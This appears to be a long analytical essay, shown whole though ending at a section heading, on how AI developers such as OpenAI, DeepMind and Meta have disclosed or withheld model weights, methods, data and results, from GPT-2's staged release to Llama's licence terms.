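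To examine what extremists could do with GPT-2, a group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned it on texts from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. The model produced propaganda that reproduced the vocabulary and most of the views of each. OpenAI monitored public forums to find out whether anyone was trying to misuse the model. It found people discussing spam and phishing, but no malicious code and no actual cases of misuse. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. OpenAI believed that press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted the discussion, so the warning may have given people the idea. The company conceded that it could not rule out misuse by states or sophisticated criminals, who don't usually plan in public.

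### The objections of 2019

The machine learning teacher Jeremy Howard reported the next day, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), that academic researchers in language processing mostly disliked the decision. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. The technology site Packt Hub collected some of their Twitter posts. Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and the chipmaker Nvidia, called OpenAI's conduct the "opposite of open" and accused it of spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility. Mark Riedl, of Georgia Tech, thought the research was good but objected that withholding the model inflated its reputation and prevented anyone from checking it.

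Others objected that withholding the model was pointless because outsiders would rebuild it. OpenAI had acknowledged in February that some could, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. No one had released a model as large as the full GPT-2 by then, but others had released larger ones by November. The delay therefore gained OpenAI between six and nine months.

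If outsiders could rebuild GPT-2 within months, OpenAI had not prevented replication, but the people who could rebuild it were mostly at well-funded labs. University researchers without that much computing power had to wait for OpenAI to release the weights, and so did ordinary spammers. OpenAI likewise expected a staged release to affect mainly attackers with low or moderate skill. Hindering them was a real benefit because there are many of them, but the staged release also delayed academics who wanted to check the work.

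The decision also had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* rejected the comparison with Photoshop, which the world had survived even though it too could be used to fake media. It argued that faking media had never been so easy, that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth, and that AI research could continue safely only if researchers considered how others might misuse their models.

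Several developers followed OpenAI's example. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington initially kept back the larger versions of Grover, a model for writing and detecting fake news, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes a less successful attempt at staged release by Stability AI. In 2022 the company first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

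### "A misplaced worry"

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that OpenAI's worry about releasing GPT-2's weights was "obviously in retrospect" misplaced. He credited that worry with leading the company to iterative deployment, its strategy of releasing successively stronger systems so that society can adapt to each before the next arrives.

A harmless outcome is weak evidence that the caution was a mistake. If OpenAI's staff had put the chance of serious harm at 10%, they would have expected no such harm but might still have thought a few months' delay worthwhile. OpenAI also released GPT-2 in stages, so the outcome doesn't directly show what an immediate release would have done. But the delay probably didn't prevent harm, because several groups had copied the model by August and the full weights have been public since November 2019. More likely, GPT-2 wasn't very useful for deception.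 OpenAI noted at the time that people had trouble getting consistent messages out of it without a lot of supervision.

Altman is therefore probably right about GPT-2, but fears about stronger models could still be justified. In the same text, he warns that future models may make it easier to create a new pathogen.

His account of where iterative deployment came from is plausible but incomplete. Staged release and iterative deployment both involve releasing something, watching what happens and then deciding what to do next. But OpenAI's staged release ended with everyone able to download the model, whereas for years afterwards OpenAI deployed its main language models only as services, which it could change or withdraw. OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons for this major change.

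### GPT-3: a published recipe and a hosted model

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI published its paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, in May 2020. The paper covers eight versions of GPT-3, the smallest with 125 million parameters. For each version, it gives the number of layers in the network, their width, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. It also states that OpenAI trained every version on 300 billion tokens.

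A reader could use these numbers to estimate the cost of training a copy. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For GPT-3, that comes to 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10^23 operations. A competitor that knew its chips' speed could then estimate how many chips it would need and for how long.

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights. In June OpenAI (2020) launched an API through which approved customers could send text to the model and receive its continuation. It gave three reasons for doing this instead of open-sourcing the model:

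- Revenue from the API would help pay for research, safety work and policy work.
- The models were so large and expensive to run that only larger companies could have used the weights. An API would make them available to smaller organisations.
- OpenAI could respond to misuse. It could cut off a harmful customer, whereas it could not adjust access to an open source model.

The second reason is true. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes, more than any single graphics processor could hold in 2020. That was a reason to offer an API, but OpenAI could have released the weights too, and large companies and some universities would have run the model themselves. Revenue better explains why OpenAI withheld the weights, because rivals who had them could have undercut its prices.

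Preventing misuse also justifies withholding the weights, and OpenAI backed up this argument with specific controls. It reviewed each application before launch, asking how open-ended it was, who would use it and how the customer would deal with misuse. It considered tools with a narrow purpose or a person checking the output less risky than tools that let anyone generate unlimited text on any subject. It prohibited harassment, spam, radicalisation and fake grassroots campaigns.

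These controls limited outside research. OpenAI received tens of thousands of applications for its academic access programme and began with a very small number of researchers. Those it admitted could test GPT-3's output but could not examine its weights. OpenAI also told customers that it was constantly upgrading its technology, which can improve a product but makes it harder for researchers to repeat earlier experiments.

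### What Microsoft got

Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019 and built the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. On 22 September 2020, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" the model. The same day, OpenAI (2020) said, without using the word "exclusive", that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products and services. It told API customers that nothing would change for them.

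API customers could submit examples to adapt the model to a task, but the model stayed on servers OpenAI controlled. Microsoft's licence let it take the technology apart and build it into its own software. A spokesperson quoted in Gizmodo's *Microsoft Lands Exclusive License for OpenAI's Astonishing GPT-3 Model* said the licence gave Microsoft "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model", including technical advances. The spokesperson mentioned only code, but Microsoft would also have needed the weights to run GPT-3 on its own. Gizmodo asked which areas the exclusivity covered but received no immediate answer. Neither company disclosed the price.

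Microsoft said the deal "democratizes AI technology" because researchers, hobbyists and businesses could all use the API. This is wider use, the first of the four meanings of democratising AI that Seger and colleagues identified. The deal gave only Microsoft a greater part in developing the model, and gave the public no say in how either company governed it. Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft to accelerate AI solutions for customers after exclusively licensing OpenAI's GPT-3* also found the deal hard to reconcile with OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity.

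OpenAI's concern about misuse is compatible with licensing GPT-3 to Microsoft, a large company that has a reputation to protect and can secure the files. It is a less convincing reason for making the license exclusive. Each additional licensee would have made a leak somewhat more likely, but OpenAI could have set the same security conditions for a second company. Exclusivity mainly protected Microsoft's advantage over its competitors.

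### GPT-4: withholding the description

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 as a paid service. The 98-page document that came with it, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), describes the model in a few sentences. GPT-4 is a transformer, like its predecessors. OpenAI trained it to predict text, using public and licensed data, and then fine-tuned it with human ratings of its answers. The company declined to give further details of:

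- the architecture, including the number of parameters;
- the hardware;
- the amount of computation used in training;
- how it put together the dataset;
- the training method.

The report gives two reasons for this, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", without indicating which reason applies to which omission. OpenAI promised to share more details with unnamed third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of transparency.

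Most of the report is about what GPT-4 can do and what might go wrong. OpenAI published its scores on dozens of tests, including a simulated bar exam on which it did better than about 90% of human candidates, and an account of its risks and the measures against them. It also released software for testing models. But even the scientific results in the report are hard to check. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final error rate shortly after training began, by fitting a curve to much smaller models:

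L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computation used in training, L is the model's error in predicting text, and c is the part of the error that more computation won't remove. The prediction was accurate, although the small models had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI could therefore test a design cheaply before paying for the full run. Outsiders could learn that the method had worked, but they couldn't repeat the experiment because the published chart gives computation only as a fraction of GPT-4's and the test text was OpenAI's private code.

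### Sutskever's explanations

Ilya Sutskever, by then chief scientist, said the secrecy was primarily a response to "a competitive environment" in which rivals could quickly copy GPT-4 (Kahn, 2023, *OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*). He expected safety to become important later, as models grew more capable. Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research* quotes him telling The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". The following month, in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), an interviewer asked whether safety or money had driven the decision. Sutskever replied that models were not yet capable enough for safety to have driven it and that AI was in a "competitive phase".

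When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that open-sourcing makes no sense for anyone who expects AI to become extremely powerful, and predicted that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years.

This description of the change is odd because Sutskever had already planned, in his 2016 email, to share less as AI became more powerful. By his own account, AI had still not reached the dangerous stage in 2023. Competition had led OpenAI to become secretive earlier than his safety argument required. His prediction has not come true so far either, since OpenAI itself resumed releasing some open-weight models in 2025.

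His argument about future models is more serious. At Stanford he granted that open source AI could prevent a concentration of power in a few companies, and called it "a great thing" at lower levels of capability. He then imagined a model that could set up a biological laboratory by itself, doing the paperwork, renting the space and hiring the technicians. Releasing such a model would be irresponsible, he said, though people could debate where the threshold lay. The example supports withholding a model's weights, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI should conceal how many parameters GPT-4 has, which only an organisation able to train a similar model could use.

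### The researchers' criticism

Ben Schmidt, of the company Nomic AI, wrote that people could "call it shut on 'Open' AI". Fortune (2023) reported that others proposed renaming OpenAI "ClosedAI". Schmidt told Vincent that users need to know what a model was trained on to judge where it will fail, just as he wouldn't trust a self-driving car in snow if it had been trained only in warm places. William Falcon, who ran the software company Lightning AI, accepted that a business was entitled to keep secrets. But he thought OpenAI was setting a bad precedent, because outside researchers can't propose fixes for a system without knowing how it was built.

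Sutskever partly agreed. He told Vincent that if more people studied these models, "we would learn more about them, and that would be good", and said OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for this purpose. Such access helps researchers find faults, but it helps less with explaining them unless it includes the kind of information OpenAI left out of the report.

Some observers suspected that OpenAI was also keeping its training data secret to protect itself from lawsuits. Artists and the picture agency Getty Images were then suing the makers of image generators for training on their work, and publishing a list of sources makes such a lawsuit easier. When Vincent asked Sutskever whether this was OpenAI's reason, Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not answer when Vincent asked whether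 OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data.

Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for secrecy but worried about the centralisation of power. She objected to a company deciding alone what to release, and wanted independent third parties to have a greater role in examining a model's risks and deciding whether to release it. OpenAI's promise to consult third parties fell short of this because OpenAI would choose the advisers and could ignore their advice.

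### What OpenAI discloses in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, first to selected customers. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* described it as the company's first model with critical cybersecurity capability. Safety is therefore a more plausible reason for withholding Astra's weights than it was for withholding GPT-4's, as Sutskever had predicted. Competition, OpenAI's only strong reason in 2023, remains a strong reason as well.

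OpenAI has said more about Astra's hardware than it did about GPT-4's. It announced that it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors in Texas. That number indicates the project's scale, but calculating the computation used also requires knowing how long the processors ran and how efficiently.

OpenAI also publishes reports on its safety tests, as it did for GPT-4. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company revised it to clarify which tests of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) were designed after training. It added a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't prove the model reliable in every setting. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI attributed improvements in alignment to changes that included the mix of training data and how it graded the model's answers. These disclosures help readers judge the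 company's safety claims, but readers still have to trust the results it reports.

The largest change concerns training data and came from legislation. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which the European Union's AI Act requires, covers the types and quantities of data. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers to publish information about their training data in 12 categories. The law firm Goodwin (2026) described OpenAI's first filing under the California law as a short summary that touched on each category, and Anthropic's as more structured. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that both companies described their data only in general terms and left out details of particular datasets that they considered commercially sensitive.

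A novelist can't learn from a general description whether OpenAI trained a model on her books. In December 2025 a lawyer for OpenAI urged California's legislators not to require developers to answer that question, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). He pointed instead to the company's growing cooperation with copyright holders, including its contract with the Associated Press.

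## Results published without the model, from AlphaFold 3 to OpenAI's mathematics papers

Scientists can check published work by verifying that the result is true or by reproducing it with the same method. If a developer withholds its model, outsiders cannot reproduce the work unless the developer describes the model well enough for them to rebuild it, which OpenAI declined to do for GPT-4. Whether outsiders can still verify the result depends on the kind of result. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how it was found, but it is hard to check that a model makes accurate predictions without using the model.

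### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. Working out one shape by experiment can take months. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. When DeepMind published its paper on the model in *Nature* in July 2021, it also released the weights and the code for running them. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of predicted structures, which held more than 200 million by 2022. Biologists could look up a protein there without knowing how to program, or, if they could program, run the model on a new protein.

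DeepMind did not release AlphaFold 2's training code. An academic project called OpenFold wrote its own and trained an equivalent model, which it could do because the experimental structures DeepMind had trained on were in a public archive.

AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and ligands (small molecules that include most drugs). The paper, published in *Nature* on 8 May 2024, described the design at length and included pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps), but DeepMind released neither working code nor weights. MacInChem's *AlphaFold 3 is out but* (2024) contrasted this with AlphaFold 2, whose code was publicly available on GitHub.

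Researchers could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website, for non-commercial work. The site allowed ten predictions a day, according to the GGR Newsletter, a student publication. The Fraser Lab, a structural biology group in San Francisco, noted that the site offered only 20 natural metabolites and ions. Chemists therefore couldn't test the model on their own drug candidates, although its accuracy with ligands was one of the paper's main claims. The lab said it could not reproduce the paper's figures.

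### The letter and the journal's defence

Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center reviewed the paper for *Nature*. He repeatedly asked for the code and never got it, according to a protest letter that he and other scientists sent the journal on 14 May. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) reported on the letter. The signatories accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but argued that DeepMind had disclosed only enough for an announcement on its own website. More than 1,000 scientists signed, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*. *Nature*'s policy required authors to make their code promptly available to readers "without undue qualifications".

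*AlphaFold3* (2024), an editorial in Nature, replied by explaining why the journal had published the paper without its code. It argued that companies do much of the world's research and publish little of it, so journals should work with them to get more of it peer reviewed. The Fraser Lab called this argument a "canard" and accused the journal of bending its rules for corporations.

The editors had a point, since other scientists can learn far more from a paper with pseudocode than from a press release. But peer review is worth less when the reviewers can't test the program. *Nature* could have insisted that DeepMind give reviewers confidential access to the code, which would have done little harm to DeepMind's business.

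*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, also appeared to give biosecurity as a reason, according to an opinion piece in Undark. DeepMind had not explicitly given that reason. It had said that a website struck the right balance between research access and its commercial interests, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*.

Those interests lay mainly with Isomorphic Labs, a London company that DeepMind had spun off to discover drugs. Demis Hassabis ran both. In January 2024 Isomorphic had signed agreements with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis worth up to almost $3 billion if the research succeeded. Any competitor with AlphaFold 3's weights could have tested its own compounds on the same model for free. The website's limits fit this concern closely, because biologists could study natural molecules but not the new ones that drug companies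 care about.

### The release of the code and the independent versions

Soon after the protest, DeepMind promised to release AlphaFold 3's code within six months. It did so on 11 November 2024, for non-commercial use only. Anyone could download the code, but DeepMind gave the weights only to academics who applied for them. Goddard (2024) told colleagues in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* that approval took two or three days.

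| | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | AlphaFold 3, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Code for running the model** | Public | Withheld, with an outline in the paper | Public, for non-commercial use |
| **Weights** | Public | Withheld | For academics, on request |
| **Use by drug companies** | Allowed (for the weights, since 2022) | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The November terms bar commercial use, so they would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. An application form may deter a bioterrorist, but a ban on commercial use mainly affects competitors, so the terms support the commercial explanation for the original secrecy better than the biosecurity one.

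Other teams had already started rebuilding the model from the paper. By the end of 2024, the Chinese company Baidu, the start-up Chai Discovery and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had each released a model based on AlphaFold 3's design. The MIT group reported that its model, Boltz-1, was about as accurate as AlphaFold 3, and published the weights and training code under a licence that allows commercial use. The OpenFold project released a preview of OpenFold3 in October 2025. Woody Sherman, who chairs the project's executive committee, is also an executive at a drug company, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*.

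AlphaFold 3's paper described the method well enough for skilled teams to build working versions themselves, which is good evidence that the method is sound. MacInChem therefore went too far in writing that publishing without source code makes it impossible for other scientists to check the work. But those teams needed months and a lot of computing power, and a rebuilt model can't confirm the exact scores that DeepMind reported for its own.

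In 2026 drug companies can therefore use several models like AlphaFold 3, though AlphaFold 3's own licence still excludes them. Isomorphic Labs has meanwhile become more secretive. In February 2026 it reported that its new drug design engine was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how proteins bind to ligands. It published the scores but not the system's design, so other teams can't rebuild it as they rebuilt AlphaFold 3.

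### DeepMind's rules on publishing

The *Financial Times*, citing current and former staff, reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Researchers had to persuade several colleagues before publishing, and had to wait six months to release generative AI papers that the company considered strategic. One source couldn't imagine the company now releasing the 2017 paper in which Google researchers introduced the transformer. Staff also said that DeepMind had blocked a paper that made Google's Gemini models look worse than their rivals.

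DeepMind replied that it had always been committed to advancing AI research and was updating its policies in a way that preserved its teams' ability to publish. It pointed out that it still published hundreds of papers a year. This doesn't contradict the report, because a company can publish that many while holding back the few that would help its competitors most. A six-month delay is much less serious than permanent secrecy, although it can last for most of the time that a new technique gives its owner an advantage. Blocking unflattering results is worse for science than delaying papers, because readers can allow for a delay they know about, but if a company publishes only the comparisons it wins, its published record becomes misleading.

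### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 28 August 2026 OpenAI began training a new internal model. By 21 September it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI had announced many of these results without giving details, and mathematicians wanted to see the proofs.

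AGMAI, an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, asked mathematicians how AI labs should release such work and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first recommends that labs stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use, and the rest is advice for labs that continue to do so.

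OpenAI published its results on 6 October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counted 722 papers on 372 problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said it had drawn on the group's advice, but it did not accept the request to stop. It argued that it had to keep testing internal models on mathematics to build better tools for scientists, and said it was working to release the model responsibly.

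*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined what OpenAI had disclosed. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 results as full solutions, or about 234, which is 6% of the problems attempted. In another 27% of the results, the model had solved special cases. OpenAI reported that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

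The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the papers. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also repaired 14 other proofs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

### How a computer checks a proof

None of the three withdrawn papers came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. About 45% of the 722 papers included some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting such code, published on a blog for mathematicians.

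A Lean proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a program can test each one against the rules of logic. Lean accepts the proof only if every step passes, and it makes no difference whether a professor, a student or a secret AI model wrote the steps. That is why nobody needs OpenAI's model to verify its theorems. People still have to make sure that the code states the right theorem. Xena illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

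For all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

This statement looks correct but is false, because zero is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would still accept it as well-formed, but would reject any attempted proof. The more dangerous mistake is a statement that is true but easier to prove than the paper's theorem.

Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had described the files only as code that accompanied the papers, and seems to have published them before all the formal versions were complete. By mid-November nobody had systematically run Xena's checks on many of the other papers, although the blog's author had no reason to expect any to fail.

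Some of these proofs are much easier to check than others. In one of OpenAI's strongest results, the model proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Lean statement is nine lines long and uses a definition from Lean's standard library, so an expert can read it quickly, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check. By contrast, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long. The author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Anyone can check these proofs in principle, but few mathematicians own the hardware that the largest ones require.

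### What a checked proof leaves out

Outsiders can check the mathematics in OpenAI's papers, but they would need the model to check that it found a proof in three hours from one prompt. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, published the day after the release, Marcus (2026) wrote that OpenAI had described neither the model's design nor its training. He couldn't tell whether the system was a step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that would work only in mathematics. His complaint that OpenAI had not disclosed the failure rate was mostly unfair, because OpenAI had given the number of attempted problems.

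That number is valuable because readers who see only successes can't tell a reliable method from a lucky one. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, compared with 9% for the October release, so the rate probably depends heavily on which problems OpenAI chooses. OpenAI disclosed little else about its method, and published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. The zeta function result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues inferred that it took much more computing than average.

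Releasing the model later would let outsiders measure its success rate on new problems. Repeating the original discoveries with another model would be harder, because any model trained after October 2026 may have learned from the published proofs. A fair repetition would need the weights from before then, or a training run that excluded the papers.

Many mathematicians also want to understand the proofs. AGMAI describes the traditional standard, under which authors understand their arguments, take responsibility for them and explain them to colleagues in seminars. When a lab publishes a proof that nobody there fully understands, others have to work out the argument and explain it. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences for this purpose.

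The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had little sympathy for the Association for Human Mathematics, a group that condemned the release because mathematicians had not asked for it. But in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) also argued for keeping human understanding central. He expected that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 cases, they could use them for many other things, some of them practical. This is the traditional case for open publication, and secrecy about the model weakens it less than one might expect, because mathematicians can learn the ideas that solve a problem from its proof. OpenAI withheld the ideas that made the model good at mathematics, but those are of more use to AI researchers.

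### Announcing a weakness and withholding the method

Publishing a discovery in cryptography, the mathematics of keeping data secret, can itself be dangerous. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two new attacks that the company's researchers found in July 2026 using one of its models. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish the details safely.

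Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that outsiders could easily verify the HAWK attack. The attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES attack only speeds up a calculation that is still impractical. Nobody can test the attack by running it to the end, so readers need a proof, and an expert has to check that the proof states the right claim.

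Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed much less on 5 December 2026, when they announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose.

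This resembles coordinated disclosure, the usual practice in computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, gives the maker time to fix it, and then publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. The deadline stops the maker from ignoring the problem, and publication lets others check the fix and avoid the same mistake.

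Anthropic and OpenAI have followed the first half of this practice. They have set no publication date, and a 90-day deadline would make little sense because the flaw is in the mathematics. No single company can repair it, and everyone who uses the affected algorithms has to replace them. The two companies originally planned to take several years to replace their own, but now expect to finish in the first half of 2027.

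Withholding the method harms defenders less than it would with an ordinary software flaw, because they already have the replacement algorithms and can install them without knowing how the attack works. Attackers would gain much more from the details than defenders would. But outside cryptographers can't confirm that the replacements are safe from related attacks, and have to accept the companies' assurance that the new standards rest on different mathematics. In the same statement, the companies wrote that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". That trust has traditionally depended on researchers publishing their attempts.

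Such secrecy has done harm before. In 1974 the IBM designers of the cipher DES knew of a powerful code-breaking technique called differential cryptanalysis. They made DES resistant to it and kept the technique secret after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes. Academics rediscovered and published it around 1990. In the meantime the Japanese telephone company NTT had designed a cipher, FEAL, that proved highly vulnerable to it. Secrecy protected users of older ciphers for about fifteen years, but it also left other designers unable to defend against an attack they didn't know about.

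The NSA's two roles also complicate the decision to tell the government first. An agency that breaks codes has a reason to keep a weakness quiet, though the government publicly urged a faster move to the new standards on 2 December, three days before the companies' statement. Every other capable lab could also learn from the statement that there was something to find. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that American labs are not the only ones doing this research, so the weakness may not stay secret.

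The companies could prove they have a working attack without revealing how it works. An outsider would publish a new public key, and a company would reply with a signature that only the holder of the matching secret key should be able to make. This test would work only if the attack is already practical, and it would reveal which algorithm is weak. Publishing the method could still do harm after everyone has switched algorithms. If the weaknesses affect encryption, anyone who has stored old intercepted messages could use the method to read them.

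## Meta's Llama and the use of "open source" for downloadable weights

DeepMind and OpenAI published results but kept the models that produced them private. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, let almost anyone download the weights of its Llama language models from July 2023, but never released the training data. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called Llama open source, and in 2024 he argued that the whole industry should do the same. By October 2026 Meta was keeping its most advanced model closed.

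### The first LLaMA and its leak

Meta announced the first Llama, then spelled LLaMA, on 24 February 2023. It came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. In Meta's tests, the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, on most benchmarks. Meta posted the code for running LLaMA but gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved case by case, for non-commercial use. A week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. It used BitTorrent, a system in which users copy a file from one another, so there was no central server to shut down.

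Meta asked websites to remove copies but kept its approval process, which it said balanced responsibility and openness. The programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, which ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop, and enthusiasts founded the forum r/LocalLLaMA. Researchers at Stanford fine-tuned the smallest model to follow instructions for less than $600, using 52,000 examples they had generated with an OpenAI model. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation.

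Meta approved researchers one at a time, which let it control who received the file first but not who had it a week later. By July it had received more than 100,000 requests for access. Even if only one recipient in a thousand were willing to leak a file, sending it to a thousand people would make a leak more likely than not. The non-commercial terms still gave start-ups a reason not to build products on the leaked weights, since they risked a lawsuit, but an anonymous spammer risked very little by ignoring them. In June 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg that Meta should have known the model would spread.

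The leak also helped Meta. In a memo leaked in May, a Google engineer called Meta the clear winner because it had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor". Outsiders were making Meta's design cheaper to run and easier to adapt, and Meta could use their improvements in its own products.

### The Llama licences

Llama 2 followed on 18 July 2023. Anyone who accepted Meta's own licence could download the weights and use them commercially for free. Meta called the model open source in its announcement, but several of the licence's terms were inconsistent with open source.

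**Large competitors.** A firm needs Meta's permission to use a version of Llama if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when that version came out. The Llama 3.2 licence keeps this clause and also counts the users of a firm's affiliates. The clause affects only a few companies, such as Apple and Google. A start-up that passes 700 million users later can keep using the version it has, but it would need permission for versions released after that. The clause still breaks the Open Source Initiative's rule against excluding any person or group, which has no exception for very large companies.

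Meta barred Llama 2's users from using its outputs to improve any other large language model. It dropped this ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, on condition that the name of any model trained on Llama's outputs begin with "Llama". This differs from the naming rule allowed by the Open Source Initiative's definition, under which an author may require a modified program to have a different name from the original.

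Meta's acceptable use policy prohibits, among other things, fraud, unlicensed medical practice and military applications. An open source licence can't restrict fields of use, even though few people would object to most of these prohibitions. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of software licences, classes the terms as "Proprietary Free" in its entry *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy 2025*.

Under Meta's licence, anyone who sues the company claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property loses the right to use the model. Some open source licences have a similar clause for patents, but Meta's also covers copyright, which authors invoke when they object to an AI company training on their books.

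In September 2024 Meta released its first Llama models that could process images, as part of Llama 3.2. It did not license them to people living in the European Union or companies based there, though Europeans could use products that others had built with them. Meta had blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. The exclusion covered all the Llama 4 models released in April 2025, because every one of them could process images.

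| | Llama 2 (July 2023) | Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Llama 4 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firms with over 700 million monthly users** | Must ask Meta | Must ask Meta | Must ask Meta |
| **Training other models on outputs** | Prohibited | Allowed, with "Llama" in the name | Allowed, with "Llama" in the name |
| **Credit to Meta** | A notice in a text file | The notice and a visible "Built with Llama" | The notice and a visible "Built with Llama" |
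| **Developers in the EU** | Licensed | Licensed | Not licensed |

These terms are hard to enforce against people Meta cannot take to court. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on an early Llama model. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but could do nothing to stop it. The ban on military use had restrained the US government more than the Chinese one, but within days Meta announced that it would allow American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

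### What Meta did not release

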